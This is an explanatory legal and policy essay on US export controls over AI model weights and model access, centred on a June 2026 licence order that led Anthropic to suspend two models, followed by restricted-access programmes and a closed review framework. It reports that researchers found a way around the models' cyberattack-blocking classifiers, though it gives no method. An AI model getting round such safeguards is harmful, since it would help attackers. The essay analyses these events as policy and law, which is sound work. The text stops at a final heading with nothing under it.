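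The rule of November 2026 finally removed 4E091, and BIS did not replace it. The National Law Review article lists what else the rule removed, including the provision on weights trained abroad, the exception for companies from listed countries and the programme for approved data centres.

The general export rules still apply to weights that are in the United States or come from there. Because the Commerce Control List now has no entry for weights, a general-purpose model would ordinarily fall into EAR99, the category for items not on the list. An American company can send EAR99 items to most foreign companies without a licence, including many in China. It still needs one for embargoed countries, companies on the Entity List and end uses that BIS restricts, such as supporting Chinese military intelligence.

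BIS can also require one company to get a licence for specified transactions by sending it an is-informed letter. The June 2026 licence order on Anthropic's models raises the separate question of access without a transfer of weights. The French developer in Norway can now usually send its own weights to India without asking BIS.

### Encrypted files and keys

Companies often store weights in encrypted form. Under section 734.18 of the EAR, sending or storing unclassified technology or software abroad with end-to-end encryption does not count as an export. To qualify, the encryption must meet an American government standard or be equally effective, and the owner must not deliberately store the file in Russia or a country under an American arms embargo.

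"End-to-end" here means that the file must stay encrypted all the way from the sender to the intended recipient, and that no third party may receive the means of decrypting it. The sender and the recipient can be the same company, so an American developer can keep an encrypted backup of its weights on a rented server in Ireland without this counting as an export.

Section 734.19 treats a decryption key like a password, so a company may need permission to hand it over, just as it would to transfer the technology itself. Sending the key can therefore require a licence even if sending the encrypted weights did not. Since the repeal of 4E091, a developer that may freely send its weights to a customer may also send the key.

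Keeping a model's encrypted weights separate from the decryption key makes it harder to say who has custody of them. Suppose a model is subject to a licence requirement, and its American developer uses three companies. The first stores the encrypted weights in Ireland; the second, in Canada, keeps the keys; and the third has servers in Brazil where the model will run.

The Irish company holds all of the weights but cannot use them. If it stopped cooperating, the developer could use another copy. The Canadian company holds no weights, but nobody can read the file without its help. Before the model runs, the Canadian company comes closest to having custody in substance, although it would need the file and chips to run the model.

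That changes once the Brazilian company loads the model. Chips normally have to work on decrypted weights, so an administrator with enough access to the servers could copy them. The Brazilian company then has custody in practice. The Canadian company can refuse to release the key again, but this will not recover a copy already made. Some chips can shield their memory from the server's operator, in which case whether the Brazilian company has custody depends on how well the shielding works.

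A licence rule for "whoever holds the weights" would fall on the Irish company, which is the least able of the three to misuse them. Section 734.18 avoids that mistake because its test is who can decrypt the file. However, the developer may lose the benefit of the section by bringing in the Canadian company, which is arguably a third party with the means of decryption. In that case, the file in Ireland is no longer end-to-end encrypted, and the developer has exported its weights there. Decrypting them in Brazil would be an export either way.

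### A licensed custodian in each country

Governments could choose who holds model weights instead of restricting who may hold them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed that the United States and its allies train frontier models together in a public-private partnership, at facilities with extensive security. He thought such a project could be more legitimate and more secure than one run by large technology companies or a single state. Access to advanced chips would be a key incentive to join.

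The partners would then have to decide how each country gets to use the model. They could license one company in each country to hold a copy of the weights and sell access to local customers. Or a central host, probably in the United States, could serve everyone over the network.

A country such as Japan would have good reasons to prefer its own custodian. Its hospitals and ministries could use the model without sending their data abroad, and a Japanese regulator could inspect the servers. The service would also continue during a dispute with the US government, whereas a central host could cut off a whole country within hours and its foreign customers could do little about it.

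The main argument for a central host is that it reduces the risk of theft. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research institute RAND, at which a company could probably keep out criminal gangs. If the leading developers could not reach that level on their own premises, ten national custodians would give thieves ten more places to try, and thieves would need to succeed at only one to get the weights. A central host can also correct a faulty safeguard once for everybody, while a partnership with many copies has to make sure that every custodian installs the correction.

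The partners could compromise by placing encrypted weights in each country and keeping the keys in one place. Each custodian would have to request a key whenever it restarted the model. That would let the partnership shut down a custodian that broke its conditions, as long as the custodian had not copied the decrypted weights. But whoever controlled the keys could also cut off a country for political reasons, which Japan would have wanted its own custodian to prevent.

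### Published weights

Once a developer has published its weights, anyone with a copy can make more, so no single custodian is left to license. 4E091 therefore excluded published weights, which BIS described as consistent with its general practice. BIS's guidelines for approved data centres also exempted "intentional publication".

As a result, an American developer would have needed a licence to send its weights to one company in India, but not to publish them for the whole world. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, argues that the exemption undercut the control. It also argues that the problem is effectively unsolvable, because nobody can meaningfully control published weights and the First Amendment's protection of code as speech is an obstacle to restrictions.

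The first point is convincing for models that are already public. But it doesn't rule out requiring a licence to publish weights, since a developer has sole custody until it releases them. The constitutional objection is more serious in the United States, but it would not stop a government elsewhere. The exemption also mattered less than the essay suggests for the most valuable closed models, because their developers earn money by selling access and have little reason to give the weights away.

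A government could instead license the companies that host published models. This would not reach every host, because a one-terabyte model fits in the memory of 13 H100s, and a small company can rent 13 of them without attracting attention. That is less than a fiftieth of the number that triggers BIS's rule on rentals. But serving millions of customers takes far more hardware, so the largest hosts are few and easy to find.

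### A contract in place of a licence

A developer can itself try to impose conditions on companies that host its model. In its August 2026 terms for GLM-5.3, a model with published weights, the Chinese company Z.ai asks large hosting companies for a security review. The terms are a private contract, and no government has to approve the host.

A contract has some advantages over a public licence. It can apply across borders, so a Chinese developer can bind an American host that no Chinese regulator could reach. It can also take effect on the day of release. Large hosts have reasons to comply even if they doubt the developer would sue, because they have reputations to protect and will probably want the next model.

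A licence for model weights is much weaker against anyone who never agreed to it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains that open-source terms rely on copyright, which generally requires a human author, but a training process rather than a person produces the weights. No court has settled whether copyright covers weights, but a developer may have no copyright to enforce. It must then show that the user accepted a contract, and American courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to.

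Suppose a large host downloads GLM-5.3 from Z.ai and clicks to accept the terms. If the host then skips the review, Z.ai has a reasonable claim. The claim is much harder to make if the host got the same file from an unofficial copy that came without the terms. A licence law would treat both cases alike, because it would apply to hosting the model however the host obtained it.

Chae and colleagues note that developers who publish weights, unlike those who sell access, often have no practical way to monitor how their models are used. Z.ai can see that a well-known cloud company offers GLM-5.3, but it may never learn of a private installation. It has no power to search a data centre and must seek any remedy in the civil courts. Because the contract belongs to Z.ai, it can also waive the review for a favoured customer or drop it from the next version.

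Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, in January 2026. Only 21.2 per cent came with a policy on acceptable use, while 61.4 per cent used permissive open-source terms. Those terms grant such broad rights that they can override a separate policy, so a list of forbidden uses posted on the developer's website may have no legal force.

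An American developer that wanted to imitate Z.ai would also have to word its terms carefully, because the EAR treats technology as published when the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. A review requirement for large hosts probably wouldn't change that status, but a ban on giving copies to certain people might. If it did, the ordinary export rules would apply to the developer's weights.

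### The four arrangements under weight controls

In the table's example, a Brazilian bank wants to use a closed American model large enough to fall under 4E091. The bank is not on the Entity List, and BIS has issued no special order for the model.

| Arrangement | Under 4E091, had BIS enforced it | Since the repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access | No licence if the weights stay in the United States; none for the developer's own servers in Brazil if they meet the storage conditions | No licence |
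| Platform resale | The same, if the cloud company is from a listed country | No licence |
| Member access | No licence, because the developer keeps the weights | No licence |
| Customer-held copy | Licence, with a presumption of denial | No licence |

Under 4E091, whether reselling a model through a cloud platform needed a licence would have depended on the cloud company's nationality. Amazon could have hosted the model in São Paulo under the exception. A Brazilian cloud company there with the same customers and equally secure buildings would have needed a licence, which BIS would probably have refused.

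Membership of a trusted-partner scheme would have made no difference to the bank as long as it only queried the model. If the developer had wanted to give the bank its own copy of the weights as a reward for membership, BIS would have treated the bank like any other Brazilian recipient. A German member could have received a copy without a licence, provided it kept the weights in a building that met BIS's conditions.

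## The June 2026 licence order on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models, even if the weights never left the company's servers. The order went further than BIS's control on model weights, which would have left most foreign customers free to query an American model over the network. Anthropic responded by turning both models off for all its customers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, says the order was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

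### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block apparent requests for help with a cyberattack.

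Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of these safeguards, and the government learned of their report. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and Anthropic refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) doesn't mention such a request and says the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness.

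The letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to apply for a licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the two models, including deemed exports. The requirement applied "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the letter as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic disabled both models late that evening (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026), but its other models kept working.

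### How serious was the weakness?

Sacks said the weakness could let Fable be used as a cyber weapon, and called the order a reluctant last resort. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who told the news site Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks.

Anthropic tested the claim by giving the tasks in Amazon's report to other models. Several less capable models, including some from other developers, found the same software flaws as Fable 5. Every model Anthropic tested could match the most serious result in the report. If Anthropic is right, a foreign intelligence service could still have obtained everything in the report by using another model after Fable 5 was cut off.

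However, these results come from Anthropic, which wanted to restore access to its product, and they cover only the tasks that Amazon's researchers tried. The same technique might have worked on harder ones. Anthropic itself expected that someone would eventually find a "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. The government had not publicly explained its concern by 24 June, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), so outsiders could not compare its evidence with Anthropic's.

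Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also says the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the centre did agree, it is hard to see why the same department thought the old safeguards justified an emergency order.

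### The end of the order

Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Lutnick confirmed the change on X (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 became available again on 1 July. Some American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 a few days earlier, after Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners in a second letter.

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* attributes the decision to Anthropic's security commitments. The company promised to give officials earlier access to powerful new models for testing before a broad release, to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks, and to set aside computing power for government research.

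Commerce ended the dispute by withdrawing the licence requirement, so outsiders never learned how long an application for a Fable 5 licence would have taken or what conditions BIS would have attached.

### Two legal grounds

An is-informed letter takes effect immediately, without BIS first publishing a rule for comment. The law firm Mayer Brown, in an analysis on Mondaq, identifies two legal grounds for the June letter.

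The first is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which authorises Commerce to set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The statute also sets a procedure. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as they believed section 4817 required, before treating the models as an emerging technology. A confidential letter that took effect the same evening would be hard to reconcile with a duty to give public notice. Commerce could reply that interim controls exist for cases that can't wait, but it would have to show that the statute lets it skip the procedure.

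The second ground is section 744.22(b) of the EAR. It lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will go to military-intelligence users or uses in certain countries, including China and Russia. This broad coverage helps the government because the item does not have to be on the Commerce Control List, and BIS had stopped enforcing that list's entry for model weights.

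The order's application to every country is a bigger problem. Anthropic needed a licence to let a dentist in Lisbon use Fable 5 to draft letters to patients. The Mondaq analysis accepts that public reports about these models' abilities gave BIS some reason to worry about foreign military intelligence, but calls it unprecedented to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

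The government might answer that the risk of diversion exists everywhere, because a Russian intelligence officer can open an account through a front company in Lisbon. But the same is true of almost any online service, and the officer could also use a front company in Delaware, which would not be a foreign person under the rules.

### Is access an export?

Both legal grounds concern exports, reexports and in-country transfers. Lutnick's order to cut off foreign users therefore works only if giving someone access to a model counts as one of these. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter covered sending or taking the models out of the United States, as well as releasing them to foreign nationals.

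When a customer in Canada asks Fable 5 a question, the model computes the answer on a server and sends it back. The customer never sees the model's weights, design or source code. The Harvard Law Review essay cites BIS's 2016 statement that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. On that view, a customer who could in theory learn something about the model by querying it has not received the model.

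BIS's older opinions on cloud computing support the same conclusion, and they were still on its website when it sent the letter. Congress was also still debating whether to give BIS power over remote access. Rozenshtein takes the House's vote for the Remote Access Security Act as a sign that members thought existing law did not reach foreign use of American software over a network. The pending bill supports the same reading as BIS's opinions, but it does not settle what the current statute means, since Congress sometimes legislates to remove doubt.

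The government has three arguments for treating at least some access as an export.

One objection concerns distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. A customer can acquire some of a model's capabilities this way without receiving its weights. Anthropic has complained that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek do this. The Harvard Law Review essay replies with a comparison to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, yet the EAR do not treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

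The comparison is weaker for customers abroad, because sending them object code would be an ordinary export. But Anthropic does not send its customers any code. Distillation also requires far more queries than most customers make, so the risk of distillation would better support a limit on the number of queries than a ban on all queries.

A stronger argument is that some of a model's answers may count as technology under the EAR, which define the term to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items. Rozenshtein suggests that this arguably covers answers that help someone build controlled tools for a cyberattack. Just Security makes a similar point about designs for missile guidance and radar, which a foreign user might obtain from a model without holding its weights. Sending such an answer abroad would look much like emailing a controlled blueprint.

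This argument would support a licence for particular answers. Most of what Fable 5 writes, such as a summary of a meeting, contains no controlled technology. To justify blocking every answer, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which the two sides disputed. Lutnick also named the models as the controlled item. According to the Mondaq analysis, he did not identify any other controlled item that the models were necessary to develop, produce or use.

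The government's case is strongest for Anthropic's foreign engineers. Anyone who can open the file containing the weights has access to the technology, and according to both Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review essay, the export rules could cover this. Rozenshtein warns that such a control might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. The control would not cover an employee who only types questions into Fable 5, because that employee sees no more of the model than a customer does.

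Another problem for Commerce is that the EAR exempt published software. The Harvard Law Review essay calls this a plausible way out for Anthropic. If letting a customer query Fable 5 amounts to releasing it, then Anthropic had arguably released it to the public on 9 June, even though it kept the weights secret. Commerce would have to explain why letting customers query a model counts as exporting it but not as publishing it. Mythos 5 doesn't raise this problem, because Anthropic had offered it only to selected partners.

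The essay also considers whether the Treasury could have issued the order under its sanctions powers, which it has already used against Russia to restrict some cloud services. One obstacle is that the sanctions statute protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Another is that the Treasury has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter.

Rozenshtein calls the legal framework "facially plausible", which is true for the weights and perhaps for some answers. The objections are stronger for ordinary use of the model, because BIS would have to abandon its long-standing view of cloud services and has not published any reasoning for doing so.

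### A narrower reading

The Mondaq analysis suggests that BIS may have wanted to control the offensive capabilities of these two models without claiming power over AI models in general. That reading would make the order a narrower precedent. On the broader reading, any company that sells an AI service to foreigners or employs them to maintain its systems might need a licence.

Some of the evidence supports the narrower reading. Lutnick did not restrict Anthropic's other models, and Rozenshtein mentions reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on rival models with comparable cyber abilities. The sequence in which the models returned also fits, since an official worried about attackers would care about who could reach the dangerous capabilities. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, came back first, for organisations that the government had approved, while Fable 5 stayed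 off because anyone could use it.

The letter's wording contains no such limit. It required a licence for using Fable 5 to translate a recipe as well as for using it to look for weaknesses in a power company's software. If capability was the test, Commerce should also have applied it to other developers' models with similar abilities, and the four House members asked whether it had. The narrower reading may well describe what worried officials, but the letter gives no threshold that a company could use to work out whether its next model needs a licence.

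### Why a rule about foreigners reached everyone

Under the EAR, a foreign person is a company incorporated outside the United States or, with a few exceptions, anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order did not bar an American in Ohio from using Fable 5, but in practice it amounted to a blanket ban, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* observes.

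Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time. ISACA's *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability* explains that blocking by location is technically easier. A network address shows roughly where a customer is, but not their nationality, and a German student in Boston may share one with her American roommate. Anthropic might have had to check location as well, because the letter covered "any destination worldwide". On a literal reading, this would also stop an American citizen on holiday in Berlin from using the model.

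Checking account holders' passports would not have solved the problem for company accounts. An American company may have one account and hundreds of employees, some of them foreign, as well as customers who use the model through the company's chatbot. Anthropic would have had to rely on the company to identify them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* tells developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls based on users' nationality.

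The short deadline made these problems worse. With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic could perhaps have kept Fable 5 available to individuals who proved their citizenship and to companies that promised to exclude foreign staff. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the shutdown to say it might collect data on citizenship and nationality, which suggests it was preparing for an arrangement like this.

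Transformer argues that the government wanted to block Fable 5 for everybody and knew that Anthropic could comply only by doing so. The official who spoke to Axios said the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, which lends this some support. But officials may simply not have considered how a company would check nationality. If Transformer is right, the order has a further legal weakness, because a power over exports does not authorise Commerce to stop Americans from using an American product at home.

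### What the cloud platforms did

Cloud companies were also selling Fable 5. AWS offered it through Amazon Bedrock and the Claude Platform on AWS (AWS, 2026). The letter clearly applied to the Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic runs itself, but less clearly to Bedrock, which AWS runs.

AWS nevertheless cut off its Bedrock customers from the models on 12 June. In a notice reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), AWS told them that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions" to support compliance with the order. Reuters' *Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* gave the same explanation. The website The State of AI reported that Microsoft's services also lost the models. Google's customers apparently lost access too, since Anthropic promised on 30 June to "re-enable" access on Google Cloud along with AWS and Microsoft.

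AWS could have argued that it needed no licence of its own to keep serving French customers from the copy it held. An is-informed letter binds the company that BIS informs, and Lutnick had written to Anthropic. AWS's notice mentions only Anthropic's request, not a letter addressed to AWS.

This argument would have been risky. A company that knowingly helps another break the export rules can be liable, and Commerce could have said that Anthropic was exporting the model through AWS. Commerce could also have sent AWS its own letter within hours. AWS had little to gain from a dispute over one model, especially since Amazon's researchers had reported the weakness.

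Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) confirms that Fable 5 was working on Bedrock again on 1 July, the day Anthropic restored its own service.

The arrangement worked because Anthropic needed to ask only a handful of large companies to stop, and they agreed. If dozens of independent hosts had held copies of the model, Commerce might have needed to write to each one or publish a rule covering them all.

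### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. It had built its platform with Anthropic's models, and its developers include Canadians working from Canada.

Legion asked the court to set the order aside and said it would also seek to block enforcement while the case went on. It called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", because competitors would pull ahead while it waited. Legion's main claims, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), were that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. According to the Harvard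 Law Review essay, Legion also argued that the model and its answers were protected informational materials.

The lawsuit named Lutnick among the defendants, but Anthropic was not a party. According to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, worried that the government could impose the same curbs on another developer, such as OpenAI.

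Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July, in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims after Commerce lifted the order. The case therefore ended without a court deciding whether access to a model is an export. The next company to face such a letter will have to litigate that question from the start, and Commerce may again lift its order before a judge can rule.

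### No general rule

The House members asked Commerce whether it planned to send similar letters to other developers or to make a general rule through the usual public process. Commerce does not appear to have published a general rule on access to models since. Rasser (2026) wrote on 23 July, in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, that the United States had no trusted, standardised process for evaluating the security risks of the most advanced models. An executive order of 2 June had set up only a voluntary review. BIS's chip-rental rule of November 2026 affects access to models indirectly, through the licences that foreign data centres may need.

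The Mondaq analysis suggests that BIS could write a general rule by placing models with specified technical features in 0Y521, a temporary category for items with no permanent entry on the Commerce Control List. Developers would then know in advance which models BIS wanted to control. But listing a model would not by itself make access to it an export, so BIS would still need either a convincing reading of "release" or new authority from Congress.

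### The four arrangements under the order

The table applies the letter of 12 June as Lutnick wrote it, assuming that a court would accept access as an export.

| Arrangement | Was a licence needed? | Who had to apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access | Yes, for foreign users and probably for anyone abroad | Anthropic |
| Platform resale | Unclear if the cloud company runs its own copy | Anthropic, if the resale counted as its export; the cloud company only if BIS informed it too |
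| Member access | Yes, for foreign members and American members' foreign staff, until Lutnick exempted some of them | Anthropic |
| Customer-held copy | Yes, if Anthropic sent the weights abroad or gave them to a foreign person | Anthropic |

If a court rejected the idea that access is an export, the first three rows would change to "no", except where the model's answers contained controlled technology. The fourth row would not change, because a customer abroad who downloads the weights has received the model itself.

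Anthropic does not offer customers their own copies of Fable 5, so the fourth case, which would have exposed a gap in the order, did not arise in June. If an American bank had lawfully received a copy before 12 June and then sent it to its London office, Anthropic would not have exported anything, and the bank would not have breached Lutnick's letter, because he had not sent one to the bank.

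## Access limited to members and trusted partners

A developer can let only approved organisations use a powerful model. Officials might then decide that no licence is needed, accept the developer's list of organisations as meeting a licence requirement, or start approving each organisation on the list themselves. The licence order of 12 June covered Mythos 5 even though access to it was restricted.

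### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. Members could use Mythos 5's predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public because hackers might exploit it.

Anthropic chose the members. According to its *Project Glasswing*, they were 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Members paid $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million that it wrote, but Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits towards these costs. They could use the model through Anthropic or the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds.

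The launch partners used the model for defensive security work. Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether they could also use it on behalf of their customers. This hardly matters for a company like Cisco, whose customers receive repairs to its equipment without using the model themselves. It matters more for a security firm such as CrowdStrike, which protects other companies' systems. If CrowdStrike searched a client's network with Mythos Preview, the client would get much of the benefit of membership even though Anthropic had never vetted that client.

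### The White House and new members

At the end of April, the White House told Anthropic that it opposed the company's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* attributes the objection to concerns about security and computing power. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) reports that the two sides had only recently begun to repair relations after Anthropic refused to let the military use its software without conditions.

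Anthropic replied that computing power was "not a constraint" and that it was discussing new members with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The White House's objection had no legal force of its own, and no licence rule covered the model at the time.

On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, bringing the total to around 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company had worked closely with the US government, existing members and the security industry for several weeks beforehand. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model. Anthropic did not say whether officials had approved the new members, so the government may have dropped its objection or helped to choose them.

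### The executive order of 2 June

On the same day, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave several departments 60 days to set up a voluntary review of the most capable models.

The review begins with a classified test of a model's cyber capabilities. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether the model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask for this decision while still building the model.

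The developer of a covered model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, although some summaries describe them as 30 days before public release. If a developer planned to give partners the model on 1 October and the public on 1 November, the government could have it from the beginning of September. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to The Washington Times (2026).

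The developer can "collaborate with" the government to select the trusted partners, but the order does not settle who prevails if they disagree. The stated purpose of early access is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. Officials are also asked, in another section, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate.

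The order also states that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing or releasing AI models. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, accordingly describes the order as stopping short of formal licensing. The briefing also warns that the review could miss important models if major developers decline to take part.

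The disclaimer prevents officials from using section 3 as their authority for a licence requirement, but it does not take away their powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. The Commerce Department could therefore impose its licence requirement on Anthropic ten days later without relying on the order or contradicting its wording.

### Two announcements on 26 June

On 26 June, Lutnick's second letter exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from Commerce's licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mondaq. The letter also exempted Anthropic's own foreign employees, but did not address Fable 5.

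Anthropic announced that the government had approved the use of Mythos 5 by a group of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Anthropic's own vetting was no longer enough to give an organisation access, because Commerce also had to exempt that organisation. Foreign organisations that Anthropic had already vetted apparently had to wait until Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June.

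On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners. It had planned to release the model to everyone, but the government asked it to start with a limited preview. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who called the change "bad news". OpenAI described the preview as a short-term step while it worked with officials on "a repeatable process for future model releases".

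OpenAI also said it had shared the partners' participation with the government. This could mean that it simply gave officials a list or that it asked them to approve each name. The government's role in the wider release is clearer. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

Neither OpenAI nor the government has described GPT-5.6 as subject to a licence requirement. But for about 12 days, customers outside the group, much like American organisations waiting for Mythos 5, could not use the model until the government was satisfied.

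### The August framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the voluntary framework but would not publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that companies at a White House meeting on 4 August agreed to the arrangement.

The public knows about the framework mainly from people who attended the meetings. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not make either condition clear. During the 30-day review, a company must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log who uses it. Several officials, rather than a single office, take part in the review.

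Developers of open models face no review, and the framework states that it does not restrict open models after release. This exclusion does not follow from the order, which bases the NSA's decision on cyber capability. If two models were equally good at breaking into computers, the framework would cover the one with private weights but not the one anybody could download. The administration may have wanted to protect open models from regulation.

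Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that the White House did not let companies invited to the meeting take away, scan or photograph the text, so they had to rely on memory. A month later, they still had questions about how to contact the government, who would review their models and which models the framework covered. One source summarised the definition of covered models as the government telling developers, "you know what I mean".

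Companies that did not attend knew even less. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry concern that these companies might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Axios' sources thought the framework would probably leave out many developers with less advanced models anyway.

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked for the text, the names of the participants and the government's legal authority. It sued on 1 September (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) alleges that new models were already going through the secret review.

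The government soon released 132 pages of records, but these revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

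### Restricted models in the autumn

By the autumn, Anthropic was taking applications from organisations that wanted its restricted models. *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes one programme for cybersecurity teams and another for life scientists. The price had fallen to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, less than a third of the price of Mythos Preview. By default, Anthropic keeps members' data for 30 days to monitor for misuse. Some cybersecurity customers who are already exempt can remain so until Anthropic introduces a system that stores the data on the customer's side.

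Like their predecessors, Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 share one underlying model. A member therefore gets access to certain capabilities of a model that everyone else can already use for ordinary work. This makes it harder to apply the executive order, under which the NSA designates whole models. If the NSA tests the model without safeguards, it would presumably have to designate both products or neither. If it tests each product as sold, it might designate Mythos but not Fable, depending on how well Fable's safeguards withstood the tests.

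OpenAI made a similar division with GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release on 3 September. Axios describes Astra as the first model to reach OpenAI's highest cybersecurity risk threshold. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI limited the full cyber functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI said in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that it planned to expand access and offer less restrictive safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September (Business Today, *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*, 2026).

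A developer has its own reasons to restrict a dangerous model, including protecting its reputation and avoiding lawsuits. A restricted release is therefore weak evidence of government control unless the developer or an official says the government asked for it, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6.

The administration also turned to agreements about how developers govern themselves. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) welcomed one such voluntary agreement as a step towards self-regulation. On 3 December, officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to discuss the administration's AI accord. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The milestones from that meeting concern audits and internal controls, and do not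 require developers to get official approval for a customer or a release.

### Is this a licensing system in fact?

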